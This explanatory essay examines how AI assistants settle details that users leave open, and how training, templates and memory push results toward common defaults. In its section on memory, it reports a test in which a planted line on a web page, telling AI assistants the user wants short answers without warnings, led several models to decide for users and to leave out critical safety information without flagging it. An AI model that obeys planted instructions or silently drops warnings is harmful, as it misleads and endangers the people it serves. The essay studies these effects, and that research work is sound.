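# Preserving the User's Ownership of Choices an AI Assistant Fills In

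## What a request leaves open, and what it means to own a choice

An AI assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and produces writing, pictures or software, or carries out an errand. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. People tend to write short requests, so the result always contains many details they never mentioned. When the assistant settles those details, it saves the user effort, but the user may receive a result full of decisions they neither made nor noticed. An open choice is a detail of the result that the user's request does not fix. A request is underspecified if several different results would satisfy its wording equally well.

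By December 2026, people delegate errands as well as documents. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They now come with a $20-a-month subscription (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can send email, book travel and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

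### A website for a restaurant

Suppose that the owner of a small restaurant asks a website builder for "a warm, welcoming site for a family-run French restaurant". Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, use this sentence to illustrate vibe coding, in which a person describes software in plain language and an AI system writes it. Platforms such as Lovable turn a description like this into a working site within minutes. The sentence fixes a mood, a cuisine and the fact that a family runs the place. Ten of the choices it leaves open, from the easiest to undo to the hardest, might look like this to a restaurateur who knows her kitchen well and web design hardly at all:

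| Open choice | How much she would care | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Typeface | Little | Easy: one further instruction |
| Palette | Somewhat, since colour carries much of the "warmth" | Easy |
| Layout | Somewhat | Easy before launch, a nuisance once she has added pages |
| Photographs | A great deal: a generated picture may show dishes she does not cook | Easy to replace, though guests may have seen it |
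| Text, including the family's story | A great deal | Easy to correct, though guests may have read it |
| Form of the menu (typed page or uploaded file) | Somewhat, because she changes it every week | Moderate: she has to enter everything again |
| Language (English, French or both) | A great deal, if some guests read only one | Moderate: every page needs a second version |
| Web address | A great deal | Hard, once it is on her cards and in search results |
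| Booking system | A great deal: her evenings depend on it | Hard: reservations and guest lists sit with the provider |
| Visitor data kept | Little, until a guest complains | Hard: deleting data does not call back copies |

The two rankings differ. She would hardly notice the typeface and could change it in a minute, so a poor guess there does almost no harm. Visitor data also ranks low among her concerns, but a poor guess about it can do damage that she is unlikely to look for and cannot repair. Her indifference comes partly from not knowing that the choice exists. The rankings also vary from person to person. A restaurateur who once designed posters would put the typeface near the top, and the assistant cannot tell from a one-sentence request which of the two women it is helping.

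Boussioux and colleagues write that the "production stack", meaning the model and the product around it, settles whatever the builder leaves unstated. A model default is the option a model tends to pick for an open choice when nothing about the user suggests another, such as a particular serif typeface for anything French. A production-stack default may come as much from a template, a component library or a theme as from the model. The restaurateur cannot see which of these gave her the row of rounded cards under her opening photograph. Researchers often cannot tell either. Boussioux and colleagues note that their study does not separate the model's tendencies from the platform's templates, general web conventions or the builder's taste.

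### Why no request can be complete

A longer request would help, up to a point. If she adds that the site should be in French and English, she settles the language but raises the question of which one visitors see first. Each further sentence likewise settles one question and raises a smaller one. A description that left nothing open would amount to the site's code, which she went to the assistant to avoid writing.

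A request can also be incomplete because the user has not yet decided the details or cannot put them into words. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and draws on the philosophy of action to describe the intentions users bring to them. It cites Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are partial, meaning that people commit to an end and fill in the plan as they go. It also cites Michael Polanyi's observation that "we can know more than we can tell". A person may recognise the right result on sight without being able to say in advance what would make it right.

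On this basis, Ram and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unstated detail. A detail is underconstrained if any reasonable answer will do, as with the exact spacing between two paragraphs of the restaurant's home page. It is underexpressed if the user knows the answer but hasn't said it, as when the restaurateur doesn't mention that she closes on Mondays. It is indeterminate if the user cares about the answer but hasn't formed a preference yet, which is probably the case with "warm". The restaurateur has no palette in mind, but if she saw five she would reject three, and in doing so she would form the preference that the assistant was supposed to satisfy.

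Older interactive systems had an easier task because they matched what a user did against a fixed list of plans or actions. A user who makes an open request often has no complete intention for even a capable assistant to discover. Filling in details is therefore part of helping, since the assistant would otherwise have to ask several hundred questions. It also influences the user. Ram and colleagues point out that a system can shape the intent it acts on without appearing to take any initiative, "as when it silently fills in a default". If the first version of the site uses terracotta and cream, the restaurateur may well come to think that those colors are what she had meant by "warm".

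### Settling, surfacing and handing back

An assistant can respond to an open choice in three ways. It can settle the choice silently, making it without telling the user. It can surface the choice, making it and telling the user so that she can change it. Or it can hand the choice back, usually by asking before it acts. With the booking system, the assistant might install one provider's widget and say nothing, install it and add a line naming the provider and its fee, or ask which provider she already uses, if any. The right response depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause her and how much trouble a question would cause her.

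Three systems in the review by Ram and colleagues handle what a request leaves open in different ways. Sonora, a tool for building three-dimensional soundscapes by voice, sets a volume and position for each sound, which the user can then change. Narrative Motion Blocks, an animation tool, turns quantities missing from a prompt into sliders with starting values, so the animator can see what the prompt didn't specify. DiLogics, which automates tasks on web pages, asks the user for confirmation when the intended action is unclear.

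A choice is not surfaced just because the user can edit it. Everything in the restaurant's site is editable, and a patient reader could find every choice in its code. But the restaurateur will not read the code, so for her the assistant has made those choices silently. A forty-line summary of decisions has almost the same effect if she scrolls past it, even though the assistant has formally told her.

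A single errand usually mixes the responses. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of December 2026, describes a Dot that notices a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent leaves the user to decide whether to claim and makes the smaller decisions itself, such as how to word the claim, unless the user asks to see them. Purchases work similarly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service for the agents in which every purchase involves the user's approval and a security check. A user who approves a payment has agreed to the transaction but has not necessarily compared the sellers.

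### Four senses of owning a choice

Calling a choice on the site the restaurateur's own can mean that she made it, that she could have changed it, that she endorses it once she is aware of it, or that she answers for it. All four would normally be true of the choices in a hand-painted sign above her door, but on the website some can be true without the others.

Suppose the assistant falsely writes on a restaurant's website that the family has cooked from a grandmother's recipes since 1962, because restaurant sites often include such a sentence. The owner did not choose this claim, though she could have changed it, since it was on the screen. When a regular points it out, she does not endorse it. But she answers for it, because a guest who feels misled complains to the restaurant and not to the company that built the model. She did not choose the typeface either, but she approves of it when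 somebody shows it to her, and nobody will ask her to account for it.

The visitor data shows that being able to change something can give a user little control over it. There may be a setting three menus deep that would have let her switch the tracking off, but it gave her no real control if she never knew about the tracking. Making a choice herself can also mean little. If the assistant offers her three booking systems and she clicks the first because a table is waiting, she has made the choice and will answer for the commission the system charges, but she may not endorse the choice when she reads the terms in March.

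Endorsement looks like the sense that matters most, and for many details it is enough. If she would approve of the line spacing on being told about it, she loses nothing by not being told, and an assistant can respect her ownership of the site without making her choose it. But nobody knows whether she would approve of a choice until somebody tells her about it. Her approval may also reflect the influence that Ram and colleagues describe, since she may like terracotta and cream because she saw it first.

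People who use AI at work describe similar separations. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked respondents to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Some disowned work that they had reviewed and could have stopped; one said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Another did not understand much of a codebase that AI had helped to write and felt no responsibility for it, but still expected to have to patch it later and to be annoyed at doing so. Others felt strong ownership of things they could not have made themselves. Two respondents who could not draw used AI illustration to produce the children's books or graphic novels they had long wanted to make. Across the sample, 42% were definitely able to do the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. The sample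 was small and unrepresentative, with 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy users whom the researchers reached through their own networks, social media and university lists. The study is good evidence that these separations occur, but it can't reliably show how often.

### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

Felt ownership, which psychologists call psychological ownership, is a person's sense that a result is theirs. It can differ from how much of the result they decided. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a paper on writing tools, describes it as a feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. The standard account is *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations* (Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, 2001). An earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, extends the feeling to ideas, words and artistic creations. It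 cites observations from the 1930s of young children who treated a nursery rhyme as theirs because they had heard it first. The children had not written the rhymes, so their feeling of ownership did not depend on authorship.

Boussioux and colleagues list the theory's three sources of felt ownership as exercised control, intimate knowing and self-investment. The restaurateur exercises control when she tells the assistant to move the menu to the top and sees it move. She gains intimate knowledge by going through the site until she knows what is on each page and why. She invests herself when she rewrites the family's story or spends a Sunday photographing the dining room. If the assistant builds the whole site within minutes from a one-sentence request, she gets very little of any of these. Wei and colleagues link the case of the respondent baffled by the codebase to a lack of intimate knowledge.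 Later experiments with writing tools test the role of control more directly.

Each source can also produce the feeling in someone who has decided little. A user who gives twenty small instructions about button colours can feel very much in control while the layout, the booking system and the tracking stay as the builder supplied them. In a class of graduate students who each built a site for a different real business, Boussioux and colleagues found no detectable association between how much control a student reported and how far the finished site differed from the others. They had only 57 answers to that question, so they could have missed a modest association. Still, a student who felt in charge could not tell from one site how much of it was a common default, because that requires comparing it with many others.

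### How researchers compare results

Researchers usually make such comparisons with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model computes from a text or an image so that items with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors a and b point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, or cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, score 24/25, or 0.96. Boussioux and colleagues used an image model called DINOv3 to turn a screenshot of each of 73 home pages into a vector, which gave 73 × 72 / 2 = 2,628 pairs. After multiplying the scores by 100, they found an average of 22.8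 and a maximum of 86, for two IT consultancies whose sites were built by different students. These scores rank pairs within one collection under one model, and can't be compared with scores from a different model. Nobody has yet calibrated them against human judgement, so a score of 86 does not mean that a visitor would find two pages 86% alike.

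## How a model fills in what the user did not say

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. The restaurateur didn't name a typeface, but her site's code needs one, so the software draws it using the probabilities the model has learned for text and code of that kind. The result depends on the model's initial training data, how its developer trained it afterwards, and what the product adds to her request.

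### Learning which options are common

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. If most French restaurant sites in that collection use a serif typeface, the model will likely use a serif when it generates one. Researchers call the resulting model a base model.

Models can strongly favor an answer even when another option is a more common word. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. "Carrot" made up 92% of the answers for a vegetable, while "potato", which is more frequent in ordinary text, made up only 4 of 828. Across the categories, the leading answer averaged 63%, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen answers in proportion to word frequency.

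The base models that Parikh could examine already tended to prefer the same favourites. Parikh compared the probabilities these models gave to about six popular answers per category. The models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Much of the ranking is therefore set before a developer trains the model to be an assistant, and later training mostly changes how far ahead the favourite is.

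### How preference training sharpens the odds

That later phase, post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows. Raters compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no more useful, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward for an answer y to a request x as

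r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives it, which stands in for familiarity. The weight α measures how much familiarity counts with raters, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to the request. Preference training then looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving far from the base model, with a penalty of strength β on the distance. The known solution to this problem multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because the reward contains the logarithm of the base probability, that multiplication produces a further power of the same probability:

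π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. The new model then raises the old probabilities to the power γ and renormalises. Suppose the base model gives a French restaurant a serif typeface 60% of the time and a sans serif 40% of the time, and that α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives about 77% and 23%. The effect is stronger when the remaining probability is spread over many alternatives. A palette with a probability of 30%, competing with seven others at 10% each, ends up with 79%.

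An open choice is a case of this kind, at least for a rater who has never met the restaurateur. Nothing in her request makes one typeface more useful than another, so the rater favors the more familiar one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses. Both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 did the rating in one of these, so the bias is not confined to people.

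These results show that α is probably positive, but they don't give the exponent for any real model. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and β varies between developers. Raters may also have preferred familiar text because it was clearer or better organised, differences that remain even when two answers are matched on correctness.

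Supervised fine-tuning also narrows a model's answers, often more than preference training does. Zhang and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3, through its training on a poetry task, scoring diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between poems. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after preference training 10.8%, so the larger drop in points came during supervised fine-tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the training data matter as well. They compared two lines of the open model Olmo 3 that went through the same kinds of stages with different data. The line trained on worked answers from only two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in the preference stage. The line with broader data lost 38% and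 23%. Both finished with little more than a third of the original diversity.

Parikh's tests of open models point to the same stage. When asked to "pick a word", the base version of one Olmo model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the top answer, at 14%, and preference training then made it rarer. But fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety. Typicality bias is best seen as one cause among several, with good evidence that it exists and weaker evidence about how much it contributes.

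### Asking for several answers at once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user or the product's developer asks the model for several answers, such as five, with a probability for each, instead of one answer. When asked for a single joke, the model gives the most typical one, but when asked for a set of jokes, it gives a typical set, which contains more variety.

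In one example, a model asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it produced stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses at his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. After preference training, the Tulu model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with about a quarter with direct requests.

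The probabilities may contribute little. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. The gap between the last two was wider for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. Verbalized sampling also uses more computation, and smaller models lose some quality. With five home pages, the restaurateur could see that "warm" has several meanings, but she would have to read and compare them.

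### Different models, similar answers

Switching to another model may not free a user from the first model's defaults, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models and describes 25 of them in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from real conversations 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's own answers to one request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and two from different companies both opened their sales text for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

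High similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of their similarity.

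Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had described metaphors for time as falling into two groups, rivers and weavers, though the current version of their paper describes only two visible regions in a projection. Of the original answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, so there was one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same may only be reflecting them.

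*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 open models with human answers to the same 390 requests in 13 languages. The human answers came from a public dataset, with about three per request. Average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The paper showed that length does not explain the repetition within a model, but it did not run that check on the comparison between models.

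Parikh's one-word answers avoid the problem of length and need no embeddings. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Parikh compared 20 categories with a survey in which American students had listed examples, counting only each student's first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. In one category, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers but 31% of the students'. Effective diversity is the number of fully distinct items that would be as varied as the set being measured. With one vote per model, it was 2.2 answers per category for the models and 8.9 for the students. The students were a narrow group from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

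Even when models avoid the most common answer, they tend to choose the same few alternatives. When models did not answer "ketchup" for a condiment, 91% of their answers were "mustard". When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. In this test, 22 of the 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on.

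The similarity is mostly in what models write about, and less in how they write it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, using the ratio

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where the three distances are those between random answers, between different models' answers to one request, and between one model's own answers to it. N is 1 if switching models adds no variety beyond asking the same model again. For embeddings, the distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, which gives 0.905. For the overlap of exact word sequences N was 0.341, and for the way answers open it was 0.115. Newer models also repeated themselves more than older ones while growing less alike on most of the measures that changed. For the restaurateur, a second assistant may well bring different sentences and a different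 structure, but probably much the same idea of a French restaurant. That gives some reason to expect AI-assisted prose and websites to resemble one another.

### What the product adds to the request

The model rarely receives the user's sentence alone. The company behind the product usually places a system prompt in front of it, a block of instructions that the user does not normally see. A website builder may supply a template that fixes the layout before the model writes anything. Many assistants now also add a memory of notes about the user from earlier conversations. A note such as "prefers short answers" can act as a default even though it came from the user, because she stated the preference in one setting and the product applies it in others that she was not thinking of.

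*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026) measured the effect of such notes. The test has 100 everyday decisions, each with a few saved facts about the user, a question, and two or three critical items the user needs to know. Twenty of the decisions depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Cahyono kept the facts and the question fixed and changed only the memory. One version held only the facts, and a second added the line "Prefers short, simple answers". In a third, the model had written its own notes after summarising a web page with a planted line that told AI assistants the user wanted very short answers and no warnings.

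Five fairly inexpensive models each answered every version of every question twice. An answer counted as deciding for the user if it picked an option without laying out the trade-off, and as incomplete if it lacked a critical item. Two other models judged the answers, and both had to agree.

| Model | Decides for the user: neutral memory | Short-answer preference | Planted line | Lacks a critical item: neutral memory | Short-answer preference | Planted line |
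|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 38% | 80% | 16% | 64% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 33% | 95% | 7% | 23% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 38% | 9% | 27% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 4% | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 5% |

The share of answers that decided for the user was 0% to 3% with neutral memory and 3% to 38% with a stored preference for short answers. One model told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying, and gave only the reasons for the train. When the stored preference led to a missing critical item, 78% to 96% of the answers gave no sign that anything was missing. In those cases, the user had asked for shorter answers and could not tell from the response that the model had also made a decision for her.

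Most of the omissions were associated with shorter answers. Across models, answers written with a memory of the user's preferences or anxieties lacked a critical item 14 percentage points more often than other answers, but only 3 points more often than other answers of equal length. A short answer can still include the critical information. When asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain, one model included the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer. After reading the planted memory, it answered "Under an eave or awning", although the user had an attached garage and needed a warning about carbon monoxide.

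The same effect can occur without memory. When the user wrote "please keep it simple" in the question itself, 15% to 55% of answers decided for her, but she had just made the request and could connect it with the answer. When a user getting help with something like a dinner menu made a passing remark that they were anxious and hopeless with numbers, the models recorded it as a lasting trait in 78% to 100% of cases. Such notes about character rarely led a model to decide for the user, though the resulting answers left out some information.

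Cahyono tested two fixes under a harder condition that combined anxious traits, a stored preference for brevity and a request to keep it simple. Instructing the model to mention any omission eliminated most unacknowledged omissions, but much of the information was still missing. Gemini's share of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%. In the second fix, before seeing the user's profile, the model listed the points she must know, then wrote a short answer around them. This reduced the share of incomplete answers to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. It also reduced the share of answers that decided for the user, from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 0% for Haiku.

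The direction of these effects is clearer than their size. Each figure for deciding in the table comes from 40 answers to 20 questions, and the 95% interval around Gemini's 38% runs from 17% to 57%. The figures for deciding when the request was to keep it simple, with or without the other cues, come from only 20 answers each. One model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and one non-expert human reviewed them. Cahyono also had a model play the user and make a plan from each answer. Its plans were hardly worse when the answer was incomplete, perhaps because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge. It is not known whether people would do as well.

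### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant that lacks a detail could also ask for it. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) offered an explanation of why chatbots seldom did. Raters in preference training typically judged a single reply. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, which these raters never see, so an attempted answer looks more helpful even if it rests on a wrong guess. Training on these ratings would teach a model to do well in one turn even when that makes the whole conversation worse. Raters may also prefer things that users don't, such as longer answers.

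Herlihy and colleagues classified 600 requests from a public collection, with the help of a model, and found that more than 23% lacked something important to a good answer. GPT-4, then a leading model, still answered most of these directly. When it did account for what was missing, it often hedged by covering many possible cases in one long reply. Prompting the model to clarify when needed gave better results with simulated users, which suggests that it could ask but tended not to. The researchers conjectured that this tendency came from training on single replies, but they did not test this by training one model on single replies and another on whole conversations.

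Later work supports parts of this account but does not test its central claim. Findings on typicality bias show that ratings of separate answers can reflect a preference unrelated to what a particular user needs. Studies of training stages show that a good deal of narrowing happens before raters compare answers, but they measured variety and did not count the questions models asked. In Cahyono's test, models with neutral memory almost always set out the trade-off, which is closer to hedging than to a blind guess. If the 2024 explanation is right, the natural remedy is to train models on the value of a whole conversation, including the questions they ask.

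### When the common option is the right one

A default is often a good guess. Suppose that 60% of restaurateurs want a serif typeface and 40% want a sans serif, and that nothing in their requests shows which they want. An assistant that always picks the serif is right 60% of the time. One that picks each typeface as often as owners want it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and one with the sharpened odds of 77% and 23% is right about 55% of the time. For a single guess, then, varying the choice leads to more mistakes. Always choosing the serif gives the same 40% of owners the wrong typeface every time, but the harm is small if they can change it in a minute.

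Some of the variety that training removes was not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. Loss of variety among correct answers made up only 38% of the lost diversity on a set of short programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, diversity fell by 63%, but a model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

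This defence of defaults assumes that what is common in a model's answers is also common among the people who ask. Parikh's survey comparison includes a case where that assumption fails. When asked for a country, 66% of the American students named their own. The models named the United States twice in 820 answers and otherwise named countries such as Japan, France and Canada. A person's most likely answer can depend on who she is. The restaurateur has her own opening hours and a booking system that already holds her guest list, and a model cannot learn either from text about other restaurants.

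## What AI assistance does to the variety and meaning of writing

Different language models tend to give similar answers to the same request, but a writer can edit a model's draft, throw half of it away or ask only for a spelling check. Researchers therefore study AI's effect on writing by examining texts that people wrote with an assistant, or texts that people wrote alone and a model then revised.

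These studies measure three effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a hundred restaurateurs each ask an assistant for help with the family story on their website. If the stories end up more alike than they would have been without it, the assistant has homogenized them, which nobody can see without comparing the stories. If it removes one owner's jokes and blunt short sentences, it has replaced her style, which a regular customer might notice from her page alone. If she wrote that the family nearly closed the restaurant in 2009 and perhaps should have, and the assistant writes instead that they came through stronger than ever, it has changed her meaning. These effects often occur together, but an assistant that gave each owner a different new style would replace their own styles without making the stories more alike.

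### Better stories that resemble one another

A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, raised the question that much of the later work addresses. Some participants could use ideas from a model while writing stories, and others could not. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), the AI-assisted stories were rated more creative but were significantly more similar to each other.

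The two findings are compatible because readers rate one story at a time. A twist can seem fresh to a reader who hasn't seen it in forty other stories, and the writer hasn't read those stories either. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the AI's suggestion, and the loss of variety is visible only when the stories are compared.

The gap is widest between writing done entirely by people and writing done entirely by models. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed each story through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person handled each stage of the human stories, and a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage of the AI stories. Independent readers gave the AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.35. Among stories from the same prompt, diversity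 (again 1 minus the average similarity) was 0.19 for the AI stories and 0.53 for the human ones. Two AI stories written separately both featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the daughter he has lost.

When revising, people often dropped or transformed what the previous person had written, so a story about a young man asleep on a bench could become one about an AI waking up. GPT-4 Turbo mostly kept the plot and reworded it, and paraphrase made up 44% of its operations. Newer models may behave differently, though tests of more recent models also found a good deal of repetition.

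*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that results were, on average, slightly more alike when people worked with AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI-assisted result would be closer to its peers than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

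This average covers quite different tasks. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), the effect was strongest when people looked for ideas on a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. There was also a small effect in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread, and in new tasks that people did after they had stopped using AI. The second result would mean that the influence outlasts the assistance, but few studies support either result.

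de Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a subtle effect can matter because so many people use similar systems. The number of users does not make any two stories more alike than the experiments found, but it does leave fewer stories that no model has touched. The authors also stress that they found no loss of individual creativity.

### What happens to a writer's style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of style in more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. Half of the first study tracks published writing over time, so it can show only a correlation with ChatGPT's release. The rest compares original texts with versions that a model rewrote, so the researchers controlled what changed.

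For the correlational part, they scored the complexity of the writing in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers, and calculated how much the scores varied each month from January 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downward in all three collections. Only the news articles showed an immediate drop, and the abstracts had already been growing more uniform for years.

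Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate how much of each month's text AI had written. That share helped predict later changes in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The Reddit result depends on a delay of up to 20 months, which is long when only two years of data follow the release. Changes in who posts on Reddit, or in what its readers reward, could also have produced a trend like this.

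The experiment is better evidence of a cause. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase or correct grammar. They report that rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%. That corresponds to a fall of about 11% to 29% in the standard deviation. Of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and collection that they set out in detail, one showed a rise in variance, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, and another showed a fall too small to rule out chance.

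Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. In the second study, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's age, politics, personality and other traits from their writing, then tested the classifiers on rewritten versions. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1. For political affiliation, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where random guessing would get 0.490. For age group, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the random score of 0.244.

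The mistakes were systematic, with GPT-3.5's rewriting making authors look older, more often male, more often Democratic and less empathic than they were. Some of the accuracy may have been lost only because the classifiers had never seen text in a model's style. But in the third study, some links between words and traits disappeared. In the original texts, how much people cared about loyalty was linked to their use of words about family and words about friends. After rewriting, only the link with family words remained.

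Other evidence points the other way. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied in recent years, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Phrases shared across papers became more common from 2021 but were back at their historical level by 2026. Words typical of AI text peaked around 2024 and then declined. The prose became denser, but that shift began before ChatGPT was released.

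Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. A collection of papers can use a wider range of words while its sentences become more alike in difficulty, or its ideas become more alike. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make wording more diverse but ideas more similar. They designed their test of this hypothesis around the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, counting distinct words would not reveal the loss of variety in ideas.

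### Drift toward Western styles

Several studies examine whose style texts converge on as they become more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. All participants wrote in English about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some participants inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

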